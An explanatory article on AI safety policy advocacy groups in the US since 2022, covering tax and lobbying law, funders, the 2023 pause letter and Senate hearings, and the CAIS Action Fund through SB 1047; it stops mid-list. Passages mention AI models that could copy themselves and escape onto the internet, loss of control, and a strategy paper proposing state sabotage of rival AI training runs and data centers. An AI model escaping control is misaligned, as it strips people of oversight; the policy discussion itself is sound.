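# AI safety policy advocacy organizations since 2022: how the field emerged and who is in it

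## What advocacy groups do, and who did it before ChatGPT

AI safety policy advocacy organizations are non-profit groups that press governments to reduce catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, meaning mass harm, up to human extinction, if people misuse advanced systems or lose control of them. Most of their proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, hardly anyone in Washington lobbied full-time for such proposals. By late 2026 the field had lobbyists, pollsters, specialists in state law, groups that monitor companies, and committees that spend money on elections. Much of its early money and staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and had taken up AI risk years earlier.

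### Kinds of advocacy

Advocacy means arguing for a policy and trying to persuade the people who decide on it. Policy research can stop at the argument. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at the University of Oxford, publishes studies of how states and companies might manage advanced AI. Someone who takes such a study to a Senate office and asks for a bill is engaged in advocacy. Training people for the field is a separate activity. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, for example, pays fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies, where they serve the office that hosts them.

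Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?* (2021) defines direct lobbying in tax law as a communication with a legislator that expresses a view about specific legislation. Staff of the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that closed in 2025, did this when they asked congressional offices to change the wording of draft AI bills. Grassroots lobbying is a message to the public that expresses a view about specific legislation and includes a call to action, such as a request to phone one's senator. Grassroots organizing is the wider work of finding volunteers and keeping them active. PauseAI US, which wants a treaty against the most advanced AI, runs local groups and workshops where members contact their elected officials.

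Other groups try to influence policy indirectly. The AI Policy Institute commissions opinion polls and passes the results to journalists and lawmakers as evidence that voters want rules. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks AI companies' safety promises and publicizes those they break or quietly rewrite. Public First, which the former members of Congress Brad Carson and Chris Stewart launched in 2025, raises money to help elect candidates who favor AI safeguards.

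Each activity rests on a theory of change, a group's account of how its work should lead to the result it wants. Lobbyists assume that congressional staff have little time for AI and will rely on a trusted person who brings finished text. Pollsters and organizers think that political will is lacking and that voters can supply it. Watchdogs bet that companies fear embarrassment, or that regulators and reporters will use what the watchdogs find. These theories can all be partly right, but they call for different staff, donors and, in the United States, legal forms.

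### Charities, social welfare groups and super PACs

A 501(c)(3) is a charity, named for a section of the tax code. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in exchange it must not campaign for or against candidates and must limit its lobbying. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), written for members of Congress, describes two tests for that limit. By default, lobbying may form "no substantial part" of a charity's activities. The IRS, the federal tax agency, judges this from all the circumstances, including volunteers' hours, with no fixed percentage; courts have allowed lobbying that made up between 5 and 20 percent of spending. Many charities can instead choose a sliding scale under section 501(h), which lets them spend on lobbying 20 percent of their first $500,000 in annual spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10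 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year may put $250,000 into lobbying without tax, including no more than $62,500 for grassroots lobbying. A charity reaches the ceiling when it spends $17 million. It pays a 25 percent tax on any lobbying above its limit, and it loses its exemption if it normally exceeds the limit by more than half, measured over four years. Chung cites a 2012 estimate that under 2 percent of eligible charities use the scale.

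Many ways of influencing policy fall outside these limits. Chung lists nonpartisan analysis, testimony that a legislature has officially requested, discussion of broad social issues without reference to specific legislation, and contact with executive agencies on matters other than legislation. A research institute can therefore have a large effect on AI policy without reporting any lobbying.

A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, may lobby without limit as long as the lobbying serves its purpose, and the IRS accepts lobbying as its primary activity. It may also do election work, but not as its primary activity, and no simple percentage defines that limit. In 2024 a federal appeals court made the limit less certain by applying a different and possibly stricter reading of the statute, though Chung doubts that the two readings differ much in practice. Donors generally cannot deduct their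 gifts, but they gain privacy. The group reports the size of each large gift on its yearly tax return but need not name the giver, even to the IRS.

Super PACs are political committees that spend money on elections. They date from 2010, when two court rulings, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*, removed limits on money for independent election spending. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, they may raise and spend unlimited sums to elect or defeat federal candidates, but may not give money to candidates or parties or coordinate their spending with them. They also may not accept money from foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks or federally chartered corporations, according to the Federal Election Commission's page *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. Super PACs report their donors, but if a donor is a 501(c)(4), the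 public may see only that group's name, not who funded it.

One organization often runs two or three of these legal entities, and the Supreme Court described the basic arrangement in 1983. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation*, a group that wanted to lobby heavily had been refused charity status and argued that the refusal violated its freedom of speech. The Court ruled that Congress had not silenced the group but only declined to subsidize its lobbying. The group could lobby through a 501(c)(4) and collect deductible gifts for its other work through a separate 501(c)(3). The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, and its lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, form such a pair. An organization can also add a super PAC, which may spend its entire budget on elections, as a 501(c)(4) may not. A charity cannot use an election fund to escape its own ban on campaigning, so the super PAC is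 affiliated with the 501(c)(4) instead.

Tax rules also affect who funds lobbying. A private foundation generally pays a 20 percent tax on its own lobbying spending, with further penalties if it fails to correct the violation, and the tax authorities may treat a charity's gift to a lobbying group as lobbying by the charity. Foundations can therefore fund research and training more easily, while lobbyists depend more on individuals who will give without a tax deduction.

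### How to measure a group from outside

Form 990, the yearly tax return of a US non-profit, is the best single source on an organization's size. It is public and shows revenue, spending and top salaries, with a schedule for political activity. The public copy of a public charity's return omits donor names, but a private foundation must disclose its donors. With an extension, a group whose year ends in December can file as late as the following November, so a new organization may work through an entire session of Congress before its first return appears. A charity and its lobbying arm file separate returns, so measuring their combined size requires both, with any transfer between them counted only once.

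Lobbying disclosures come faster, within about three weeks of the end of each quarter, and name the lobbyists, the issues and the bills. But they omit some people and groups that lobby. Under the Clerk of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), people count as lobbyists only if they contact covered officials more than once and spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. An organization with its own lobbyists need not register unless it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A director who occasionally visits Congress may never appear in the database, so a group's absence from it is weak evidence that the group has no contact with lawmakers.

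The dollar totals need even more care, because they are estimates of spending on one activity and a poor guide to a group's whole budget. They include staff pay, overhead, research done for use in meetings and fees to outside lobbying firms. Those firms file their own reports, so adding the two figures together counts the fees twice. The totals mostly exclude public persuasion. Speeches, articles and grassroots lobbying are not lobbying contacts under the federal act, as Alliance for Justice's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025) notes, and the Clerk's guidance excludes the cost of placing advertisements that urge citizens to contact their representatives. A group could spend $3 million in a year, most of it on research, events and advertising, and accurately report $200,000 of federal lobbying.

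Filers round any amount of $5,000 or more to the nearest $10,000, which distorts small totals. A group that spends $5,700 each quarter and a group that spends $14,900 both report $10,000 a quarter, or $40,000 for the year, although they actually spent $22,800 and $59,600. Many AI safety groups were small enough in their first years for this to matter.

Filers also don't all count the same things. The guidance offers three methods, and a box on each report shows which one the filer chose. Method A uses the definitions in the federal lobbying law. Method B, open to charities, and Method C, open to certain other organizations, use definitions from the tax code. Filers who choose a tax definition must include any state and grassroots lobbying it covers, even though the federal lobbying law would exclude it. Two groups with identical programs can therefore report different totals. State registers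 provide some of the missing information, though using them takes patience. *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots, Grasstops, and Public Affairs Campaigns* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that New York may require registration once a group spends more than $5,000 on letter-writing campaigns or rallies aimed at legislation.

The evidence that lobbying filings are honest is reassuring but limited. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, checked a sample of 101 quarterly reports for *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026). It estimated that filers could document their income or expenses for 94 percent of reports, and that about 2 percent of those were off by $10,000 or more. About 22 percent of reports may have failed to properly disclose past government jobs, which matters to anyone who uses the filings to trace former congressional staff. The audit covered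 only submitted reports. The law does not require the auditors to look for organizations that failed to register, or to determine whether a report covers all the lobbying that took place.

A group's staff page is the quickest way to see how large it is and what kind of people it hires. But these pages rarely separate full-time employees from part-time advisers, they may omit contractors, and they can list the same person under both a charity and its lobbying arm. Groups remove people who leave, so only archived copies show growth and turnover.

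Grant databases list the grants that large funders report making, usually with a date and a purpose. They show dependence on a single donor better than tax returns do. But individual donors don't have to publish their giving, and some funders list only some of their grants. Political grants are among the most likely to be missing. A published grant may also cover several years, so its amount is a poor estimate of the recipient's annual income.

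### Funders, and the field in November 2022

Three funders recur in the history of these groups.

- Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. It has mainly directed the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna through their foundation, Good Ventures, and Coefficient Giving (2025) put the total at over $4 billion across all causes.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money chiefly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, backed several lobbying groups early.
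- The Future of Life Institute, which received a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, both makes grants and campaigns in its own name.

Open Philanthropy had supported AI safety since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. It mostly funded researchers, policy research institutions such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and fellowships that placed technically trained people in government. Apart from the tax rules, one reason to favor research over campaigning was that a weak paper usually wastes only the effort put into it, while a clumsy campaign can tie an issue to one party or fix a bad rule in law for decades. Many people in the field also expected to have time, and wanted to work out which policies to ask for before campaigning for them. Critics later replied that good proposals do not reach Congress on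 their own, and that a field with hundreds of researchers and a handful of advocates had the balance wrong.

Advocacy groups were already working on AI before 2022. Civil-liberties organizations had fought facial recognition and biased algorithms for years, and an international coalition had campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2013. EA donors had also tried electoral politics, though not over AI. In the spring of 2022, a super PAC with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former AI governance researcher who ran on pandemic prevention and lost a congressional primary in Oregon. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, less than three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, and the EA movement lost one of its largest sources of money.

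Before ChatGPT, hardly any groups lobbied for laws against catastrophic risk from AI. The Future of Life Institute came closest, with staff who already dealt with governments in Washington and Brussels. Encode, then a student network called Encode Justice, campaigned mainly on algorithmic bias and civil rights. The Center for AI Safety was a new research charity in San Francisco. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, the oldest organization in the field, was still devoted to technical research and did not turn to public argument and policy until 2024.

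## 2023: public warnings and the first new groups

In the spring of 2023, scientists and the heads of AI companies began telling politicians that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear war. Senators wanted to know what to do about it, but few advocates were in Washington to advise them. Most of the field's first lobbying groups formed over the following year to do so.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute acted first. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), signed by scientists and technology executives, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If companies did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety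 protocols, audited by outside experts.

The institute dates the letter March 22, but the letter drew wide attention a week later. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, signed on March 29, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

The proposed six-month pause made the headlines, but the signatories also asked lawmakers for new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, a system of audits and certification, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. The institute followed with a paper of policy recommendations on April 12, though neither document was a draft bill.

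No leading lab paused, and Congress did not take up a moratorium. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, raised the letter at a hearing in May but described it as a moratorium on "any further AI development." According to the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, corrected him, saying it covered only systems beyond GPT-4. Marcus added that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally" and cared more about limits on deployment. By his count, about 27,000 people had signed by then, and the total later passed 31,000.

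### The May hearing

That hearing took place on May 16 before a Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, with Hawley as its senior Republican. The witnesses were Marcus, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Christina Montgomery of IBM. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each of them for two or three rules in plain English.

Altman proposed a new agency to grant and revoke licenses for AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities. He also wanted safety standards with specific tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and audits by independent experts. Marcus asked for a safety review before wide release, like the one for new drugs; an agency that could recall products; and funding for safety research. Montgomery argued for rules on particular high-risk uses of AI and told Senator Lindsey Graham that she saw no need for a new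 agency.

Graham, a South Carolina Republican, preferred Altman's answer. So did Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, who said he had come to think an agency was essential. The law firm Pillsbury also listed Richard Durbin and Cory Booker as supporters. Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in enforcement, was more wary, warning that companies would "run circles around" an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

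The senators were alarmed mostly about harms they already knew from social media, and the support for licensing did not mean that they shared the advocates' main concern. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Near the end of the session, Hawley listed the dangers as lost jobs, invasion of privacy, manipulation of behavior and opinion, and damage to elections. Marcus remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risk."

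Blumenthal and Hawley followed up in early September by announcing a framework for legislation. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models would have to register with an independent oversight body, which would license them and could audit them. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, but it did not appear. The two senators did not introduce a bill on federal evaluation of advanced AI until September 2025.

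### One sentence on extinction

On May 30, two weeks after the hearing, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the danger of human extinction from AI as "a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories.

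The statement asked for no particular policy, so people who disagreed about pauses and licenses could all sign it, but legislators who were persuaded had no proposal to vote for. The heads of three leading labs signed it, which made it hard to dismiss extinction as a fringe worry.

The clearest reactions came from executive branches rather than legislatures. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* contrasted the new mood in Washington with a briefing a few months earlier, when the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction. President Biden's administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies in July, and on October 30 Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models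 to report their safety tests to the government. The administration had been working on AI before the statement, so it is hard to tell how much the statement contributed to these measures. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Schumer's forums

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat, first announced his push for AI legislation in April, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Majority Leader Schumer Continues Push for AI Framework* (2023). That was within weeks of the pause letter, but also of GPT-4's release.

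On June 21 Schumer presented a framework with five aims: security, accountability, protection of democratic foundations, explainability and innovation. In his speech, published by Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he put innovation first, calling it the "north star," and said safeguards mattered partly because the public would otherwise resist the technology. He also mentioned the risk that people might be unable to manage AI at all.

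Schumer thought ordinary hearings, which give each senator five minutes for questions, were too slow for AI. He proposed "AI Insight Forums," where executives, scientists, workers' representatives and critics would argue around a table while senators listened. One of the ten planned topics was "guarding against doomsday scenarios." Committee chairs would still have to propose the bills, Axios (2023) reported.

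The Senate held nine closed-door forums on AI between September and December 2023. Leaders of established organizations took part. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, attended the October forum on innovation, and Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at the December forum on doomsday scenarios. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap in which they urged $32 billion a year in non-military AI spending and left regulation to the committees. A House task force issued its own report that December. Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, complained that neither contained draft legislation that would meaningfully address existential risk. He found the words "existential" and "alignment" only in two footnotes, both dismissing such risks as unsupported by rigorous evidence.

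### Was the opening wasted?

Jason Green-Lowe has made the best-known criticism of the movement's performance in 2023. He argues that Congress panicked that spring over warnings from people like Bengio and Altman, but the AI safety movement had no concrete policy to offer and no political network to support one, "so the opportunity was wasted." He qualified the claim with "arguably" and made it in a 2025 appeal for donations to his own lobbying group, which gave him a reason to emphasize how much a lack of lobbyists had hurt the movement.

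He is right about the missing network. Engineering societies, a technology trade group and the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge were among the organizations that submitted letters and papers for the record of the May hearing. The Future of Life Institute, which submitted a memorandum, was the only one devoted to catastrophic risk. Green-Lowe's group launched that June with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience.

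By April 2023, the movement had plenty of policy proposals but no legislative text. Several of the proposals, including audits, a new regulator and liability, later appeared in the model bill that the Center for AI Policy published in April 2024, almost a year after Kennedy had asked for specifics. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework was one page long, and a full draft in the summer of 2023 might well have helped their staff.

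It is much less certain that this would have changed the law, because Congress already had many AI bills. Mintz's *Artificial Intelligence and Regulation Update* (2023) described a "flurry" of AI proposals by June. At the May hearing, Senator Amy Klobuchar mentioned a bill she had just introduced on AI in political advertisements, and Welch said that he and Senator Michael Bennet would reintroduce their bill for a digital regulator. Although these senators had finished text and their own staff, Congress enacted neither bill.

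Green-Lowe blames much of this on bad timing, describing the Congress of 2023 and 2024 as historically unproductive and distracted by wars, leadership struggles, the budget and a presidential election. Schumer had also chosen to listen for months before anyone drafted a comprehensive law. Another group of senators, led by Mitt Romney, published a two-page framework in April 2024 and took until December to turn it into a bill, which covered only the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction.

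Green-Lowe's account describes the movement accurately but is too optimistic about Congress. Better preparation might well have led to stronger language on catastrophic risk in the Senate roadmap, or to a full draft of the Blumenthal-Hawley plan, but there is little evidence that it would have produced a licensing law. His argument still mattered, because people who believed it set up organizations to be ready for the next opportunity.

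### The groups that followed

A group's founding date depends on which event one counts. The table uses public launch and first federal lobbying because they better indicate when a group became active than incorporation does. A group can incorporate months before it has staff, or campaign with volunteers for months before it incorporates. Registering to lobby shows that a group expects regular contact with Congress. A public launch may come before or after incorporation or registration.

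| Group | Public launch | First federal lobbying | Founders | Size at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Spring 2023 | None at first; the group began with protests | Joep Meindertsma, in the Netherlands; Holly Elmore founded the separate PauseAI US | Volunteers |
| Center for AI Policy | June 2023 | Registered in late 2023 | Thomas Larsen and colleagues | Four volunteers |
| AI Policy Institute | August 2023 | Began with polling | Daniel Colson | Small staff |
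| ControlAI | Autumn 2023 | Began in Britain; US work came later | Andrea Miotti | Small campaign team |
| CAIS Action Fund | Mid-2024 | Registered in late 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, led by Dan Hendrycks | Offshoot of an existing charity |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Early 2024 | 2024 | Brad Carson and Eric Gastfriend | Small staff |
| The Midas Project | Early 2024 | Began as a company watchdog | Tyler Johnston | One founder, with volunteers |

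The AI Policy Network, a separate lobbying organization, also began to work on Congress in early 2024.

The warnings explain why the new groups formed when they did. Before March 2023, lobbyists for AI safety would have had to persuade congressional offices that the subject was respectable. After May, they could point to Altman's testimony and to three company heads who had signed the extinction statement. Green-Lowe found it "humbling and startling" how many staff members were still hearing the argument for the first time, so a new group could be useful simply by explaining it.

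The new groups varied largely because their founders disagreed about what had gone wrong. The Center for AI Policy drafted legislation because it thought Congress lacked finished text. The AI Policy Institute set out to show that voters wanted rules. PauseAI's founders agreed with the pause letter and thought it needed street protests to support it. A small amount of funding was also available. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported several of the new lobbying groups, while the field's largest funder kept most of its grants for research and training.

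### The Future of Life Institute

Unlike the newcomers, the Future of Life Institute did not have to worry about money. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded it in 2014 with Jaan Tallinn and three others to reduce extreme risks from technology, including AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. It gave early grants for AI safety research with money from Elon Musk, campaigned against autonomous weapons, and pressed the European Union to cover general-purpose models in its AI law.

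In 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave the institute a large quantity of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that had soared in price. The institute reported the gift at about $665 million. That figure depends on the price of a volatile asset and is a poor guide to yearly spending, but even a fraction of it exceeded what any other AI safety advocate could hope to raise. The institute has done little fundraising since. Unlike the Center for AI Policy, it can take an unpopular position without worrying about whether a donor will renew a grant.

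Even under section 501(h), the charity could spend no more than $1 million of its fortune on lobbying each year, so it has a separate 501(c)(4) for work beyond that limit. Its Washington staff cover many subjects, with Hamza Chaudhry prominent on national security. It has also held events with the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group.

Open letters remain its characteristic method, and it gained a wider range of allies for the later ones. In October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, the student network, in a letter calling for three US policies, including AI licensing, to address both present harms and future threats. The letter was an attempt to end the quarrel between people who worried about biased algorithms and people who worried about extinction. In February 2024 it worked with The Elders, a group of former world leaders, on a letter that grouped AI with climate change,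 pandemics and nuclear weapons, and 2,672 people signed. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition, drew more than 134,000 signatures.

In the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026, the Future of Life Institute and a broad coalition objected to companies replacing people in ever more roles and to the concentration of power in unaccountable institutions. Three years earlier, the institute had addressed its main demand, a six-month pause, to a handful of labs. It now speaks to a general public that may care more about work and dignity than about losing control of AI.

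Its audience has also grown. The institute had over 25,000 subscribers in the week of the pause letter (Akhil, 2023, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*) and later claimed more than 70,000. Signatures and subscribers are easy to collect, though, and neither figure shows that a legislator changed a vote. Since December 2024 the institute has also published the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of independent experts grades the leading companies on their safety practices.

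It has been a more cautious funder than its wealth would suggest. It pays for academic work, including doctoral fellowships in Buterin's name, but has rarely given to 501(c)(4) groups, with a fairly large grant to Encode the main exception. The richest advocate in the field spent mostly on research and its own campaigns, so the new lobbying groups of 2023 had to raise most of their money elsewhere.

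## CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety entered politics in a stronger position than the volunteers of 2023, with a research record, paid staff and several million dollars. Its one-sentence statement on extinction had also just made it known in Washington. About two months after the statement, it had a separate lobbying organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

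### The charity and its lobbying arm

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, was the Center's director in 2024, and Oliver Zhang is a co-founder, according to InfluenceWatch, a directory of advocacy groups. The charity dates from April 2022, according to *Center for AI Safety*, Cause IQ's summary of its tax filings. Its first programs were a workshop on machine-learning safety, a competition to detect hidden behaviors planted in AI models, and a fellowship for philosophers. Among researchers, the Center is now best known for its benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. One released in 2024 measures models' knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

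The tax rules gave the Center good reasons to lobby through a separate organization. Under the section 501(h) scale, its 2022 spending of $816,760 would have allowed about $147,500 of lobbying. The Center also depended on donors who avoid paying for lobbying. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which compiles grants from tax returns, shows $13.0 million going to the Center in 2023 and 2024, including about $9.2 million from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's private foundation.

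The Action Fund formed in July 2023 as a 501(c)(4). Its federal lobbying registration took effect on September 11, and it hired Varun Krovi as executive director that month. According to the fund's staff page, *Action Fund Team*, Krovi had been a chief of staff on Capitol Hill and had played a key role in a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories.

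Hendrycks leads both organizations. He is the Action Fund's unpaid president and works there about five hours a week, according to its 2024 tax return, which the data site Siviq republishes. Krovi works full-time and earned $293,975 that year, including benefits.

The legal relationship between the two bodies is less clear. On the same return, the Action Fund listed the Center's website as its own and reported that auditors had included it in consolidated accounts, which usually cover organizations under common control. Yet it answered "no" when asked whether it was related to any other organization. The answer depends largely on who controls the board, so two groups can share a president and still count as unrelated. The Action Fund's board had two voting members, one of them independent. The Action Fund also received $98,798 in donated services and facilities. The public return does not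 identify the donor, though the Center is the most likely one.

### Budget and lobbying

The 2023 figures, from Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* and Siviq, cover only the group's first few months. The 2024 figures cover its first full year.

| Action Fund | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
| Spending | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
| Of which pay and benefits | $106,636 | $570,202 |
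| Of which everything else | $32,503 | $1,824,560 |
| Employees | 2 | 4 |
| Net assets at year end | $579,731 | $1,762,122 |

The Action Fund's revenue grew almost fivefold in 2024 and its spending seventeenfold, but it still had only four employees. Almost three-quarters of the spending went to outside firms, with $501,237 going to lobbyists, $476,914 to lawyers and $765,098 to other contractors. In 2023 the group spent only $32,503 on everything except pay, so outside lobbyists received at most that much.

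The $501,237 is not comparable with the totals in federal lobbying disclosures because it combines federal and state work and omits the time that the group's own employees spent on lobbying. The return does not divide the year's spending between Sacramento and Washington.

The Action Fund finished 2024 with enough reserves to cover about nine months of spending at that year's rate. Its donors are not public. Krovi signed the 2024 tax return in November 2025, and the return for 2025 may not appear until November 2026, so the group's budget since the start of 2025 is also unknown.

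In October 2023, the managers of FTX's bankruptcy went to court for records of $6.5 million that FTX had paid the Center in 2022, before the exchange collapsed. The Center's total revenue that year was $6.66 million. The Center's link to FTX, one of the best-known frauds in the country, was a political risk for the Action Fund, which had just started to lobby Congress.

### Working inside Congress

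The Action Fund tries to persuade lawmakers of both parties directly. It says it brings lawmakers together with business leaders, national security experts and engineers; builds support for bipartisan policy with universities, civil society and industry; and teaches policymakers how to measure and improve the safety of AI systems. In 2024 it reported $164 in advertising expenses. Contractors may have done some public persuasion on its behalf, but it plainly did not expect to move Congress through mass campaigns.

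The CAIS Action Fund held its public launch in Washington in 2024 and invited Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, and Representative French Hill, a Republican from Arkansas, to give the main speeches. The Center for AI Safety says the Action Fund helped secure $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, a new testing body within NIST, and helped lead a letter in which more than 80 organizations asked Congress to fully fund NIST's AI work. Congress did provide the $10 million, but companies and the Biden administration also wanted the institute funded, so it is hard to estimate how much the Action Fund contributed.

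Funding requests suit this approach because members of both parties can support a small testing office without deciding whether AI might cause human extinction, and an appropriation can pass in a year when Congress enacts no AI regulation. But funding does not impose binding duties on AI companies. The Action Fund sought such duties only once in these years, in California.

### The fight over SB 1047

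Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in 2024. The Action Fund sponsored the bill together with Encode and Economic Security Project Action, a group that works against concentrated corporate power. In California, a bill's sponsor can be an outside group that helps draft it, finds supporters and testifies for it.

The final bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power, and some expensive modified versions of them. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from events such as cyberattacks. They would also have had to hire independent auditors from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The bill would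 have let the state attorney general sue violators and would have protected employees who reported dangers. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

The campaign put the Action Fund in public conflict with much of the technology industry. OpenAI, Meta, Google and prominent venture capitalists opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it and Anthropic gave it qualified approval after amendments. Both sides cited polls. OpenAI's opposition was awkward for the Center, which received $333,333 from OpenAI's non-profit the same year, according to Grantable.

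In July 2024, opponents of SB 1047 pointed out that Hendrycks held a stake in Gray Swan AI, a new company that sold tools for testing and protecting AI models. The bill would have required large developers to pay for safety audits, so critics argued that Hendrycks, who led one of its sponsors, stood to profit from it.

Hendrycks replied that he would give up his shares and keep advising the company without pay. He said he did the work on principle, and he challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to divest too and show that their motives were equally pure.

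The critics had identified a real conflict of interest, since a company that tests AI models could have gained from a law requiring testing, even if only a handful of developers would have had to comply at first. But the conflict is a weak explanation for why Hendrycks supported the bill. He had published on AI risk for years before Gray Swan existed, and he gave up his stake while the bill was still pending. Divesting removed his direct financial interest, but opponents could already use the dispute to argue against the bill without discussing its contents.

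The fight also led some people to change organizations. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel in 2024, moved to Encode. Nick Beckstead, who had worked on policy at the Center, helped found the Secure AI Project, which specializes in state law. When Wiener returned in 2025 with a narrower bill, SB 53, those two organizations sponsored it with Economic Security Project Action, and the Action Fund did not. Much of the experience gained in the campaign therefore moved from the Action Fund, which had paid for some of it, to other groups in the field.

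### "Superintelligence Strategy"

In March 2025 Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper treats advanced AI as a national security problem and is the best guide to what the Action Fund now asks of Congress.

Its central argument is that when one country is about to win a race to build superintelligence, its rivals have a strong reason to stop the project before it is finished, because they cannot accept either possible result. The country may keep control of the system and gain such an advantage that its rivals can no longer defend themselves, or it may lose control and put everyone in danger.

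Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states could sabotage a rival's AI project. A state might first spy on the project, then corrupt its training runs, then launch cyberattacks on the data center or its power supply, and bomb the data center as a last resort. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In this standoff, each side holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects the other to sabotage it. They think the major powers are already close to this situation.

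*Superintelligence Strategy* therefore rejects three other strategies. It argues that leaving companies alone ignores the danger, that a moratorium lacks a way to verify compliance, and that a secret government race for superintelligence, modeled on the Manhattan Project, would be hard to hide and would invite the attacks that MAIM predicts. It recommends that governments make the standoff more stable by spelling out how they would respond to a threatening project, building data centers away from cities, and eventually allowing inspections.

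The paper's other two parts cover nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and hostile states by tracking advanced chips, protecting the files that contain a trained model, and building safeguards against misuse. On competitiveness, the paper recommends making more advanced chips in the United States, which depends heavily on factories in Taiwan, in case China invades or blockades the island.

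The comparison with nuclear deterrence has drawn the most criticism, including from analysts at the research institute RAND. A nuclear launch is a clear event, while progress in AI is gradual, and states may disagree about when a project becomes intolerable. They may also miss an important software advance, which needs no new building. A successful attack might delay a rival by only a few months, yet start a war. Hendrycks has answered that deterrence doesn't require perfectly clear lines, and that states would be tempted to sabotage each other's projects even if nobody endorsed the idea.

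He is probably right that governments that feared a rival's superintelligence would consider sabotage, but they might also misread what the rival was doing and attack too early. It is less clear that their fear of attack would make anyone safer. Much of the Action Fund's agenda still makes sense if MAIM fails, because tighter control of chips is useful to Washington either way.

### Requests on chips and enforcement

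Congress can do little to legislate a standoff between intelligence services, but it can write rules for exports and pay people to enforce them. By July 2026 the CAIS Action Fund listed four priorities:

- US leadership in making AI chips
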